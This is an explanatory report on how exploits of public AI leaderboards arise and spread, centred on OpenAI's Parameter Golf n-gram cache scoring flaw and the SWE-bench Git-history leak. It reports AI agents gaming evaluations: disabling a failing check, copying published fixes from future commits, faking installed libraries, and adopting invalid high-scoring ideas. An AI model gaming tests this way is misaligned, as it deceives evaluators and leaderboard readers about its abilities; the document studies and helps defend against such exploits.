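# How discovered exploits spread through public AI evaluation platforms

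## What counts as an exploit of an AI leaderboard?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a shared test. Developers cite a high rank as evidence that their product works, and users consult the table when choosing between systems. Terminal-Bench is a leaderboard for AI agents that carry out computing tasks. Its team's 2025 notice, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, describes both uses and states that a leaderboard is useful only to the extent that it evaluates each entry equally.

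An exploit is a way to raise a score without the ability the score is meant to measure. For example, τ-bench Airline tests an AI agent as an airline's customer service desk. Some simulated customers ask for refunds on non-refundable tickets. The agent should look up the ticket, refuse the refund, and leave the booking records unchanged. The grader also passes a program that does nothing, because the records stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that such a program scored 38%, compared with 35% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting.

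### Three kinds of platform

Public AI evaluation platforms differ in what an entrant submits and who calculates the score. The entrant may be a company, a team, one person, or an AI agent acting for any of these.

A benchmark leaderboard uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring harness, the software that runs each entry and computes its score. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a change to the code. The harness then runs tests that the model has not seen. These include tests that failed on the unrepaired code and tests that already passed, and the model gets credit only if all of them pass after its change. SWE-bench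 Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems that software engineers checked by hand. On leaderboards of this kind, entrants commonly run the harness themselves and upload the results with logs of what the agent did, so the platform has to take much of the submission on trust.

The organiser of a contest either hosts the scorer, so that entrants have no access to it, or reruns the entries to check the claimed scores. OpenAI reran entries in Parameter Golf, a contest it held in spring 2026. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a small language model that, together with its training code, had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Entrants posted their code, training log and a short write-up on GitHub, where every rival could read them. According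 to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the company reproduced each entry on its leaderboard of records. A rerun exposes an invented score, but not a program that gets its score through a flaw in the scoring, because the rerun produces the same score.

A voting arena ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. On Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Under Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are known do not count. The platform turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that gives each AI model a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the method predicts that the first will win a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of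 their meetings. The ratings are the strengths that best fit all the votes. An entrant supplies only access to a model and never handles the scoring, so it can influence only the voters and the choice of which model to send.

### The gap between the test and its purpose

Hamin and Edelman formally define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. Under their definition, an AI model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They divide cheating into "solution contamination", where the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. In one example of grader gaming from their colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had to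 fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it switched off the check instead.

CAISI's *Background* judges a shortcut by the evaluator's intent. The model need not have broken a written rule, and it does not matter whether it understood, or should have understood, that the shortcut was unwelcome. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower definition. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it lies outside the scope of the task or if the rules explicitly disallow it. That suits an institute that sets its own tasks and writes down their limits. CAISI's definition fits a public leaderboard better, because an inflated score misleads readers just as much when no rule forbade the method. However, it is harder to apply when organisers have not written down their intentions, since people can then disagree in good faith about what a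 test was for.

AISI also counts attempts, and every model it tested made some. A failed attempt is not yet an exploit, because it doesn't raise a score. CAISI found many failed attempts. In some, models guessed at the secret strings that solve hacking puzzles but never guessed correctly. In others, they edited the tests on SWE-bench, which had no effect because the harness restores the original tests before grading.

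Many methods that look suspicious are fair. One Parameter Golf entrant had the model keep learning during the test. The program scored each chunk of text before learning from it, and discarded what it had learned at the end of each document. The model therefore always predicted text it had not yet seen, which is the ability that bits per byte is meant to measure. OpenAI reviewed the method carefully and accepted it.

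Contamination usually means that test material has leaked into a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam questions beforehand. Its researchers probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for certain SWE-bench Verified tasks. Contamination inflates scores, but it can happen even when a developer has done nothing to the test, because the repairs are in public code that many companies train on. Accidental contamination involves no trick that one entrant could find and another could copy, but a developer who deliberately trains on the answers has cheated. CAISI uses "solution contamination" for a different problem, in which the model finds the answer while taking the test. This can happen even if the test is newer than the model.

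Ordinary overfitting is harder to separate from an exploit. If a team tries two hundred versions of its agent on the same 500 problems and keeps the one with the best score, it selects partly for luck and for quirks of those problems, so the score overstates how well the agent would do on new ones. This is a by-product of many small choices in normal development, and some of the improvement is usually real. It becomes an exploit when the program contains stored answers instead of a method for finding them. Programmers who compete at writing short or fast code have long treated that as against the rules. *Default Rules*, one such community's list of loopholes presumed forbidden in any challenge, includes optimising specifically for the given test cases, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program.

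### Reward hacking and cheating by the submitter

Either a model or the people who submit it can exploit a leaderboard. The Terminal-Bench team has published definitions that separate the two for version 2.0 of its benchmark. Reward hacking is when a model uses a loophole to complete a task without showing the capability the task was meant to measure, most often by finding a solution on the internet. Cheating is when the submitter alters the benchmark to its agent's advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks. The team treats cheating as more serious.

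The line follows who acted, and motive does not enter into it. That is practical. Logs and files can show that somebody changed a time limit or uploaded the answers, while an outsider can rarely tell whether it was an accident. The distinction is also workable enough for people to label data with it. Harbor hosts a collection of 1,000 recorded Terminal-Bench 2 runs for testing automated judges, of which 469 carry the label for cheating at the level of the harness and 373 the label for reward hacking at the level of the task. (The mix reflects what contributors supplied, so it is no guide to how common either is.)

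Some cases will still fall in between. An agent consists of a model plus software and instructions that the submitter wrote. If those instructions tell the model to look for solutions, the submitter and the model have both contributed to the exploit. The terminology is also unsettled. CAISI and AISI use "cheating" for model behavior that Terminal-Bench would class as reward hacking.

### Three hard cases

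SWE-bench tasks come from old bugs whose fixes are online, so an agent with web access can look for the published fix. CAISI distinguishes this from the searching programmers routinely do, because nobody fixing a live bug can look up how someone else already fixed that same bug. If the score is meant to show that an agent can work out a fix, copying the published one is an exploit and reading a library's documentation is not, though a test of research skill might reward both.

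The scale of the problem seems to vary widely. CAISI found that in at least 0.1% of the runs in its older SWE-bench Verified logs, the model succeeded by looking up a newer version of the code. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited runs on the related SWE-bench Pro for Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and found that 63% of the successful solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix. The two figures have different denominators and come from different models and tests, so they do not show how fast the problem is growing. Jain's result shows that web look-up can account for most of a model's successes. Scores dropped sharply after Cursor sealed off the code's history and restricted internet access.

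Tuning a chatbot to voters' taste is harder to classify as an exploit. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena that differed from the public release. The platform said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

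Whether this was an exploit depends on what the votes are meant to measure. LMArena describes human preferences as subjective and as essential to building better AI. The Decoder reports that its operators, responding to later criticism, called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for the preferences of millions of people. On that view, a model that pleases voters has the ability being scored. The operators do not hold this view entirely, since they also adjust ratings for style, which makes little sense unless some of what voters reward is irrelevant. The clearer fault was that the rank belonged to a model the public could not get, and readers could learn little from it about the model they could get. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested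 model is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several variants in private.

The last case comes from Parameter Golf. On 26 March 2026, RoyiRa submitted an entry, *Record* (RoyiRa, 2026), with a score of 0.1003 bits per byte. The model had scored 1.1271 before the program applied its scoring-time techniques. The write-up listed six constraints, on matters such as training time, file size and the order of scoring and learning, and marked them all as passed, but an OpenAI reviewer disallowed the entry. The program adjusted the model's predictions using a table of word sequences from text it had already scored, which is harmless in itself. However, bits per byte is meaningful only if the probabilities of all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) add up to one. The program in effect looked up the actual next token and raised its probability without lowering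 the others to match, so the score no longer measured how well it predicted the text.

In *Return to the Competition*, Maio, an entrant whose own best score was invalidated by the same decision, complained that the organisers had banned the technique retroactively. The contest terms allowed this, as OpenAI had reserved the right to resolve any ambiguity at its sole discretion. Maio's complaint is understandable, but the trick can still be called an exploit from its first use. "Exploit" describes what has happened to a score and does not judge the entrant. RoyiRa, for instance, had published the whole method.

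### The stages of an exploit's life

An exploit begins with discovery, when a person or a model finds the flaw. First use comes when a scored entry relies on it. Disclosure makes the flaw known to others, and adoption is the share of entrants that use it at a given time. A fix closes the flaw by changing the tasks, the harness or the rules. Rescoring means recomputing or withdrawing results from before the fix.

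Discovery, first use, disclosure, repair and rescoring do not always happen in the same order. In Parameter Golf, the first use of an exploit also disclosed it, because entries were public. A researcher may tell the maintainer privately and publish only after a fix or a deadline (coordinated disclosure), or the maintainer may repair the flaw without announcing it (a quiet fix). People or models may also discover the same flaw independently. Rescoring depends on records and often never happens. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that agents could read a project's future fixes in its stored code history. SWE-bench keeps the logs of past submissions, so, according to CAISI, community members could assess how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

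A test's flaws come from its design, but how far a flaw spreads depends on who knows of it, can use it and wants to. CAISI's logs show that a flaw can exist without being widely used. Written solutions to the hacking puzzles in a test called Cybench were on the open web, but CAISI caught only GPT-5 (three times) and o3 (once) using them to solve puzzles. It found no such case among at least nine other models, though the runs were not a controlled comparison and weaker models may have been worse at searching. On another security test, CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, apparently independently. In the Parameter Golf contest, OpenAI saw agents pick up invalid ideas from other entrants' high-scoring submissions and keep pursuing them. Closing the loopholes would have stopped the models on CVE-Bench, but in the contest it also mattered how quickly the organisers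 ruled, because others had a reason to copy an invalid entry for as long as it stayed at the top.

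## How did one exploit spread through OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest?

Parameter Golf left an unusually full public record of an imitation cascade, a run of adoptions in which each makes the next more likely. OpenAI's terms set the contest for 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants submitted pull requests, which are public proposals to add code to a project on GitHub. GitHub numbers pull requests in order and adds a line to a pull request's page whenever another programmer cites its number in a note on their own code, so readers can trace who adopted what and on which day.

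### From 1.02 to almost zero

OpenAI supplied a starting program, which Mintlify's *Parameter Golf*, a guide to the contest, describes as a nine-layer model with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and a score of 1.2244 bits per byte (lower is better). By late March the accepted record stood at 1.1194. Progress came in small steps, and a new record had to beat the old one by only 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), according to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*

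The exploit developed from the n-gram cache used in RoyiRa's disallowed entry. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and the cache is a table of these runs. As the program works through the test text, it records which token followed each run. When a run comes up again, the program raises the probability of the token that followed it before. The method suits web text because cookie banners, navigation menus and legal notices recur word for word, and RoyiRa built a version to catch them.

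On 25 March lukacf posted pull request 702, with a score of 1.0240 and the label "100% autonomous research". The program fell back to a shorter run when it had no match for a longer one, and relied more on the table when the neural model's predictions were uncertain. Another entrant, Asukabot0, added both techniques to their own program the same day and cited 702 as the source. Pull request 779 soon followed with a score of 0.6683. Chen (2026) then made one addition to 779 and reached 0.5466.

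| Date (2026) | Pull request | Claimed bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 702 | 1.0240 |
| 25–26 March | 779 | 0.6683 |
| 26 March | 798 (Chen) | 0.5466 |
| 26 March | 868 | 0.1181 |
| 26 March | 880 (RoyiRa) | 0.1003 |
| 27 March | 933 | 0.0804 |
| 27 March | 944 | 0.0165 |
| 27 March | 959 | 0.00000035 |

In a 27 March copy of OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the contest's list of open entries, 14 of the 21 entries give a score in the title. Seven of those scores are below 1, and all seven titles mention n-grams, a cache or a memory. The other seven scores run from about 1.07 to 1.45. This one-half share is only a rough measure of adoption, since the list covers a single page at a single moment and leaves out closed entries. One entrant, aamodbhatt, posted entry 944, at 0.0165, as well as two entries titled "Legal Neural-Only", at 1.1576 and 1.1606. Whatever the motive, those two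 would still be allowed if caches were banned.

The last score in the table is absurd. At 0.00000035 bits per byte, the program would encode the entire test text, about 151 million bytes, in about 53 bits, or less than seven bytes. The title of entry 959 mentions a "Full-Rescore N-gram", which suggests a second fault. In a full rescore, the program fills its table from the whole text and then scores the same text again. Such an entry would be invalid even with correct arithmetic, because the table already contains the answers by the second pass.

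OpenAI's reviewer ruled against the technique on 27 March in a comment on entry 779. The ruling covered caches that look up the true next token's probability using a key that includes that token.

### Why the scores meant nothing

To compute bits per byte, the harness takes the probability *p* that the program gave to each token that actually came next, adds up −log₂ *p* over the whole text, and divides by the number of bytes. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. The measure works because the probabilities of all 1,024 tokens must sum to one. The program can give one token a high probability only by giving others less, which adds more bits if one of those others comes next.

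Suppose a rule gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever token turns out to come next. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits per token, which would normally indicate near-perfect prediction. The rule would have given 0.9 to any of the 1,024 possible tokens, so its probabilities add up to about 922 instead of one. Dividing each by that total leaves 1/1,024 for every token and raises the loss to ten bits, the same as guessing with no information about the text.

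Contest logs allow a conversion to bits per byte, the contest's own scale. In one run, a loss of 1.973 nats per token corresponded to 1.1686 bits per byte, which implies 2.44 bytes per token. At that ratio, the rule would score about 0.06 bits per byte before the correction and 4.1 after it. The accepted record of 1.1194 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 15% for the true token, and RoyiRa's 0.1003 corresponds to about 84%.

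The caches ended up applying something like this rule because of a shortcut in how they stored their counts. A table of every possible run would be far too large, so the programs used hashing, which assigns each item to one of a fixed number of buckets, typically about four million. One table counted how often each run occurred, and a second counted how often each run was followed by a particular token. Dividing the second count by the first should give the share of times that token followed the run. However, different items often land in the same bucket, and their counts are added together.

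Suppose a run has occurred ten times, and collisions have left a count of five in the bucket of each of the 1,024 candidates. The program looks up the true token's count, divides it by ten and gives the token a probability of 50%. It would have given every other candidate 50% too, so the probabilities would sum to 512 instead of 1. Dividing by the sum of the candidates' counts, 5,120, gives the true token a probability of 1/1,024.

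The score uses only the probability of the true token, so a program may save time by looking up only that one, as long as the probabilities for all tokens would add up to one. In the cache programs, the total would have been far too high, but their output didn't show this because they never computed the other probabilities.

### What happened when entrants corrected the arithmetic

One entrant tried to correct this publicly. Idan3011 (2026), in *[Closed] Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU (val_bpb=0.2722)*, listed eleven versions of a program whose score had fallen from 1.1855 to 0.2722. The eleventh deliberately raised the score to 0.3922 by looking up the counts for all 1,024 tokens. Idan3011 said this increase of 0.12 was the part of the earlier gain that came from inflated probabilities.

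The correction was incomplete because the program fetched all 1,024 counts but still divided by the number of times the run had occurred. On the same day, *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) divided by the sum of the counts instead. The score went from 0.3922 to 1.5134, while the neural model without the cache scored 1.1474. Idan3011 replied that their own rerun had given between 1.23 and 1.51, concluded that "the entire n-gram gain is collision artifact", and closed the entry.

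The corrected cache seems to have contributed little. Idan3011's program gave the cache and the neural model equal weight. If it averaged their probabilities, a worthless cache could at most halve the probability of the true token, which would add one bit per token, or about 0.41 bits per byte. The corrected run was close to that limit, at 0.37 bits per byte worse than the neural model alone. The rerun shows that a claimed improvement of 0.76 bits per byte could come entirely from bad arithmetic, though other n-gram programs with a larger table and a smaller weight on the cache might have kept some real gain.

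Entrants meanwhile used the faulty scores to decide what to try next. Chen measured an improvement of 0.1235 bits per byte from the addition to entry 779, more than all the accepted progress from OpenAI's starting program to the record of 1.1194.

### How to tell copying from rediscovery

Parameter Golf entrants named their sources, which is the best evidence that they copied the exploit rather than finding the same flaw separately, as AI models apparently did on CVE-Bench. shinegami-2002 (2026), in *0.8128 BPB*, credited lukacf's pull request 727 and said the hashing followed "the same approach". Chen listed pull request 779 as the base and claimed credit only for the one addition.

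Shared details that could easily have been different are the next best evidence. RoyiRa's program searched for repeated passages of 48, 36, 28, 20 and 16 tokens. On 28 March newjordan added a search with the same five lengths and cited RoyiRa's entry. Two people might independently think of searching for repeated passages, but they would be unlikely to choose the same five lengths by chance.

A shared mistake can serve the same purpose. MatoTeziTanka, a participant, reviewed 20 entries by other people in April and reported that about ten contained the same line of code, the one that mixed the true next token into the lookup key. MatoTeziTanka named three of lukacf's entries (659, 702 and 727) as the common ancestor but had not yet audited them, so the line's origin is less certain than its later spread.

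Identical code is weaker evidence of copying than it used to be, because two people who ask the same AI model for an n-gram cache may get the same line without either having seen the other's work. RoyiRa and shinegami-2002 both listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, but shinegami-2002 also credited 727, which confirms copying in that case. For entries that share the line but credit nobody, copying is likely but unproven.

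MatoTeziTanka also pointed to the log of shinegami-2002's run, where the cache found a match at 99.994% of positions, and argued that only a leak of the true token could explain such a high rate. That argument is doubtful because the program fell back to runs of two tokens, and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens allows only about a million possible pairs. In a text of 7.75 million tokens, even a cache without the leak would find most pairs already in its table.

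The record also shows that entrants who copied an idea rarely stopped there. On 26 March newjordan adopted Chen's addition. Two days later newjordan took the passage search from RoyiRa and the idea of filling the table from training data before the test began from AnirudhRahul's own n-gram entry. AnirudhRahul had posted that entry, which claimed a score of 0.0498, at about the time of the rerun that exposed Idan3011's error.

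### The part played by AI agents

Most entrants told OpenAI that they had used coding agents. In its account of the contest, OpenAI describes many entries as small changes to the current top scorers. It considers this useful on the whole, because good ideas spread quickly and others refined them. It writes that this practice also "sometimes" led agents to copy invalid ideas, but gives no count.

The public notes rarely show whether a person or an agent decided to copy. In a more revealing case from 26 March, an agent on a project run by XinghanLi66 had written in its notes that it would stick to the accepted record of 1.1194 and ignore a file marked urgent. Someone deleted that instruction and replaced the target with 0.4416, the score of a cache entry. The original target was the valid one. The note recording the change carries XinghanLi66's name and lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as co-author,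 so even here it is hard to tell whether the person or a second agent made the change. The project held off on using a still lower score, 0.2952, pending a review of whether it was legal.

OpenAI also used agents to screen entries. At times it received hundreds a day, too many for its staff to read, so during the contest it built a triage bot on Codex, its coding agent. The bot monitored new entries and flagged some for human review. OpenAI does not report how many invalid entries the bot caught or missed, or whether it was running by the last week of March.

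Participants also built review tools, and at least one made serious mistakes. On 11 April, MatoTeziTanka's automatic classifier labelled AnirudhRahul's corrected rerun a purely neural entry with no n-gram cache and recommended that OpenAI accept it. The rerun's only purpose was to show that an n-gram cache did not work. The tool also passed an entry called BackoffNgramMixer, with a score of 0.6671. It searched the code for known patterns, and its template included a warning that it could miss a technique in an unfamiliar place.

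### Why the ruling did not come sooner

OpenAI ruled two days after lukacf posted entry 702. That was quick for a contest with more than 2,000 entries, but the lowest claimed score fell from 1.02 to almost zero in those two days.

The delay was partly due to the volume of entries, but the cache programs also passed the usual checks. Earlier invalid entries had often trained on the test text before scoring it, which Maine's *Parameter Golf — Experiment Lab* gives as a common reason entries were closed. Most cache programs avoided this fault by adding each stretch of text to the table only after scoring it, so entrants could tick every box on their compliance lists, as RoyiRa had.

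Participants also disagreed in good faith. In *RFC*, abaybektursun asked for a framework to decide "the n-gram question" and argued that a cache built only from text already scored preserves the order of events. abaybektursun also reported that a cache alone could beat the neural model. Anyone who believed that web text is very repetitive could take this as a discovery about small models. To see the error, someone had to calculate the probabilities of tokens that the program had never looked up.

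The ruling did not reach everyone at once. On 28 March newjordan described RoyiRa's technique as "proven" and "legal", although OpenAI had disallowed it. The same note left another feature switched off as "legally gray", so newjordan was paying some attention to the rules. Two weeks later, by MatoTeziTanka's estimate, about 30 cache entries were still waiting for a decision on a separate question about time limits.

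### What it cost other entrants

The exploit spread through the queue of open entries while the accepted record stayed at 1.1194, so the official leaderboard showed nothing wrong. Many people watched the queue instead. On 26 March, in notes on aamodbhatt's entry 868, a rival described two-pass caches as ten times better than the accepted record but marked one of them as disputed. An honest improvement of 0.005 looked pointless to anyone reading the queue that way.

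The most measurable loss was computing time. A machine with the required eight H100 chips cost about $20 an hour, according to Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf*. An attempt at the record needed three complete runs, each with up to ten minutes of training and ten of scoring, so it took about an hour and cost about $20, not counting failed experiments. OpenAI's partner Runpod sponsored $1 million of computing for the contest, but nobody has published how much of it went into invalid caches.

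Maio had five dollars left in a computing account after reaching 0.9642 with a cache, and lost the result the day it was announced. MatoTeziTanka later judged Maio's n-gram code to be clean but estimated that scoring took nearly 15 minutes, against a limit of ten. Maio's entry may therefore have failed because of the time limit rather than the problem that prompted the ban. Entrants like Maio, who adopted the technique while its status was open, probably lost more money than those who ignored it. Those who kept to neural models got less attention and less of reviewers' time. Neither kind of loss is well documented.

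### A second wave in April

The ban named a particular construction, and within a month a different one appeared with the same underlying fault. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, examines nine entries from late April that scored between 0.90 and 1.014. The entries combined a neural model with prediction by partial matching (PPM), a classical compression method that predicts each byte from the few bytes before it. The neural model predicts whole tokens, so the entrants had to divide each token's probability among its bytes. They divided it evenly, so that each byte in a token of *n* bytes with probability *p* gets *p* to the power 1/*n*.

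With this method, the probabilities of the possible next bytes no longer add up to one. In leon2k2k2k's example, two two-byte tokens start with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each, and a one-byte token "b" has 0.5. Each of the first two tokens gives "a" the square root of 0.25, which is 0.5, so "a" gets 1 in total. Adding the 0.5 for "b" makes 1.5. The method looked safe because multiplying the bytes' probabilities gives *p* again, so the score is correct as long as PPM is switched off.

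Dividing the probability evenly made some characters seem harder for the model to predict than they were. For the word "today" with the space before it, the model gave the space a probability near 1 and much lower probabilities to the letters that followed. The entrants' formula lowered the probability of the space, and PPM then improved the score by predicting it. With that formula, adding PPM improved the score from 1.083 to 1.032. When leon2k2k2k divided the probabilities correctly and kept the same PPM settings, the score worsened to 1.121.

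All nine entries used the same formula word for word, which again suggests copying. By then, participants were checking entries against a written condition that the probabilities must form a valid distribution, so the lack of a rule was no longer the problem. The participant sharpobject found the error, and leon2k2k2k, whose entry was one of the nine, explained where the false gain came from. The analysis was ready for review on 28 April, two days before the contest closed.

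## How does an exploit reach other entrants and other benchmarks?

In Parameter Golf, entrants copied the n-gram exploit from one another's public code and usually named their source. On most leaderboards, entrants see much less of each other's work, but exploits still spread. Teams reuse a harness that already contains a flaw, agents come across solutions on the web, models find the same loophole separately, and training can make a model more likely to look for one. A SWE-bench flaw that became public in 2025 spread in several of these ways, and evaluators were still finding it in related tests in 2026.

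### How the answers got into the containers

Each SWE-bench task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds a project's code and the software it depends on. The code comes with its history in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes. Git stores a project as a series of commits, each a snapshot of all the files with a note on what changed. An agent has good reason to read past commits, as programmers do to learn why a line is there. But SWE-bench uses bugs that people fixed years ago, so a complete history also contains the fix.

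SWE-bench's build script downloaded the whole project, set the files back to their state before the fix, and removed the link to the online original. The later commits stayed in the agent's copy because Git keeps old data until it runs a clean-up, and the agent could still reach the fix through labels marking later releases.

In a July 2025 post about making the containers smaller, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates AI models, argued that a model should see the history from before the fix, as a human developer would, but nothing from after it. The engineer warned that "a sophisticated cheating model could in theory" get at the later history, but thought this unlikely with the models of the time. Epoch AI published 2,290 images (the stored files from which containers start) with the later history still inside, because it wanted them to be identical to what SWE-bench's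 own scripts produced.

In September 2025, a researcher at Meta reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were already using the later commit history. In one run, a model working on the testing tool pytest wrote that later versions had fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same fix. The models seem to have found this exploit themselves. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025, so it could not have learned the idea from Epoch AI's post in July.

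The maintainers had believed that their code for hiding later commits was enough. They attributed its failure to an ordinary bug and changed the scripts so that new images left out the later history. They also said that the flaw had affected a tiny share of runs, mostly by recent models. That may be right, but the Meta researcher had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check older logs. CAISI later searched its own logs and found some runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at later commits, but it had never opened the fix for the bug it was working on.

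### Old copies of the containers

Fixing the build scripts does not change images that people have already downloaded. On 1 January 2026 IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Chinese hedge fund Ubiquant, released a coding model called IQuest-Coder-V1 and claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. That would have put a fairly small open model, with 40 billion parameters, above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%. IQuestLab had published the logs of its runs, and readers soon found from them that the model had looked up future commits.

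The lab repeated the test in the official environment and lowered its claimed score to 76.2%, a difference of 26 tasks out of 500. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the first run had used images from before the repair. Some users suspected the lab of tuning its model to the benchmark. For this flaw, a mistake seems more likely, because a lab that knew its score was false would probably not have published the evidence.

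More experienced evaluators used old images too. Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro found that Opus 4.8 Max had taken the fix from the Git history in 9% of 731 runs, and Jain notes that the images Cursor had stored predated SWE-bench's repair. (Looking the fix up on the web was far more common, at 57% of runs.)

Some clean-up code also covered only part of a benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to other programming languages with 300 tasks. The code that built the containers for these runs removed later commits only from Python projects. For other projects, it only removed the link to the original online repository, as SWE-bench's first script had done. Task descriptions sometimes included a pull request number, which an agent could use to find the commit with the fix. After a full clean-up, none of the eight models scored higher than before,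 and Opus 4.7's score fell by eight percentage points.

In these cases the exploit spread without anyone telling others about it. Teams reused containers they believed were sound, and their models found the exploit on their own.

### The same flaw in SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks from 11 projects. Its containers also included each project's later history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites two public reports of the leak in SWE-bench Pro, one from 2025 and one from 2026. The public containers still leaked the fixes in spring 2026, although the repair had been available since September 2025 and someone had told the SWE-bench Pro maintainers that they had the same problem.

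The second report came from an audit by Datacurve, a startup that sells coding data to AI developers. In May 2026 it released DeepSWE, a 113-task competitor to SWE-bench Pro. To compare the two benchmarks, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each run had really solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that the judge marked more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as cheating because the agents had copied the fix from the Git history. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The judge marked none of the runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as cheating, and about 1% of those by Google's Gemini models.

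AI Engineer, which summarised a conference talk on the audit, gives the 25% and 18% as the frequency of attempts to recover the fix, not as shares of passes. No human checked the judge's verdicts as part of the audit, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in showing that the leading benchmark was unreliable.

The difference between Claude and GPT is also less clear than the audit suggests. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared the public SWE-bench Pro containers with copies that differed only in lacking the later history. GPT-5.4 scored 3.32 percentage points lower in the clean copies and Opus 4.6 scored 6.87 points lower, so GPT-5.4 had probably been using the later history too. Datacurve could easily have missed this. If a model uses the history on one task in twenty, and tends to do so in all three attempts at a task or in none, a sample of 30 tasks will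 contain no cases about one time in five.

Results for a single model vary just as much. Jain found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor blocked access to both the history and the web. The instructions may explain part of this variation, because Cursor saw more reward-hacking attempts when it told models to work without stopping.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* directly tested the effect of adding a line that tells the model to inspect the Git history. With that line, Qwen3.6 27B scored about 17 points higher in the leaky containers than in the clean ones, and Qwen3-Coder Next scored about 21 points higher. A submitter could therefore give the exploit to a smaller model by adding one short sentence. The sentence would look harmless to a reviewer, and the submitter might not know that the containers held the answers.

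### A different leak at Datacurve

Datacurve gave the agents in DeepSWE only the starting commit, so they had no later history to search. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* describes another mistake, in which Datacurve's testers installed the hidden tests before the agent started, "allowing the model to see the acceptance tests". Very low scores for one rival model had to be taken down as a result.

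Mentat treats this as the same leak that Datacurve had found in SWE-bench Pro, but the two have different causes. SWE-bench Pro's containers held the finished fix because nobody had deleted it, while Datacurve's testers exposed the tests by doing two steps in the wrong order. Seeing the tests should help a model, so this leak does not explain why the withdrawn scores were so low. Mentat also mentions routing errors and says the testers ran this model at its default settings but tuned its rivals' settings. The case shows that people who know about one kind of leak can still create another, but it is not an example of the history flaw spreading.

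### Several versions under one name

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit unconnected with the government's CAISI, ran into the history flaw when it added SWE-bench Pro to its dashboard. It ran the benchmark with Harbor, a shared framework for running agent benchmarks. According to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS replaced the history with a single starting commit, blocked access to GitHub and sent its changes to Harbor. CAIS warned that Harbor's official images might remain unpatched.

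From then on, two evaluators could both report a score on "SWE-bench Pro" even though only one had removed the answers. To compare the scores, a reader would need to know which images each evaluator had used, and few published scores include that information.

Scale AI's own overhaul followed in October 2026. Version 2 of the benchmark removes later commits from every container and lets the agent connect only to the model that runs it. Dan and colleagues found that closing the network led some agents, which could no longer fetch a fix, to alter or fake the software libraries installed in their containers. Such changes do not show up in the code an agent submits, but they can affect whether the tests pass. Version 2 therefore applies the submitted code to a fresh container and runs the tests there.

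### How readily models rediscover the flaw

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) includes a run in which the harness kept a project's full history. The agent had to repair bluemonday, a Go package that strips dangerous code from web pages. The task description hinted that the bug was a regression, meaning that something that used to work had broken. Before editing any code, the agent decided to look for the original fix. It found a commit with a single search by issue number and followed it almost line for line.

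This shows how little prompting an agent needs to search for an earlier fix. The behavior is hard to forbid outright because a competent programmer would also look up how somebody first fixed a bug that has come back. The agent's search was legitimate only if the commit it found is older than the code it was given, and the agent may not check.

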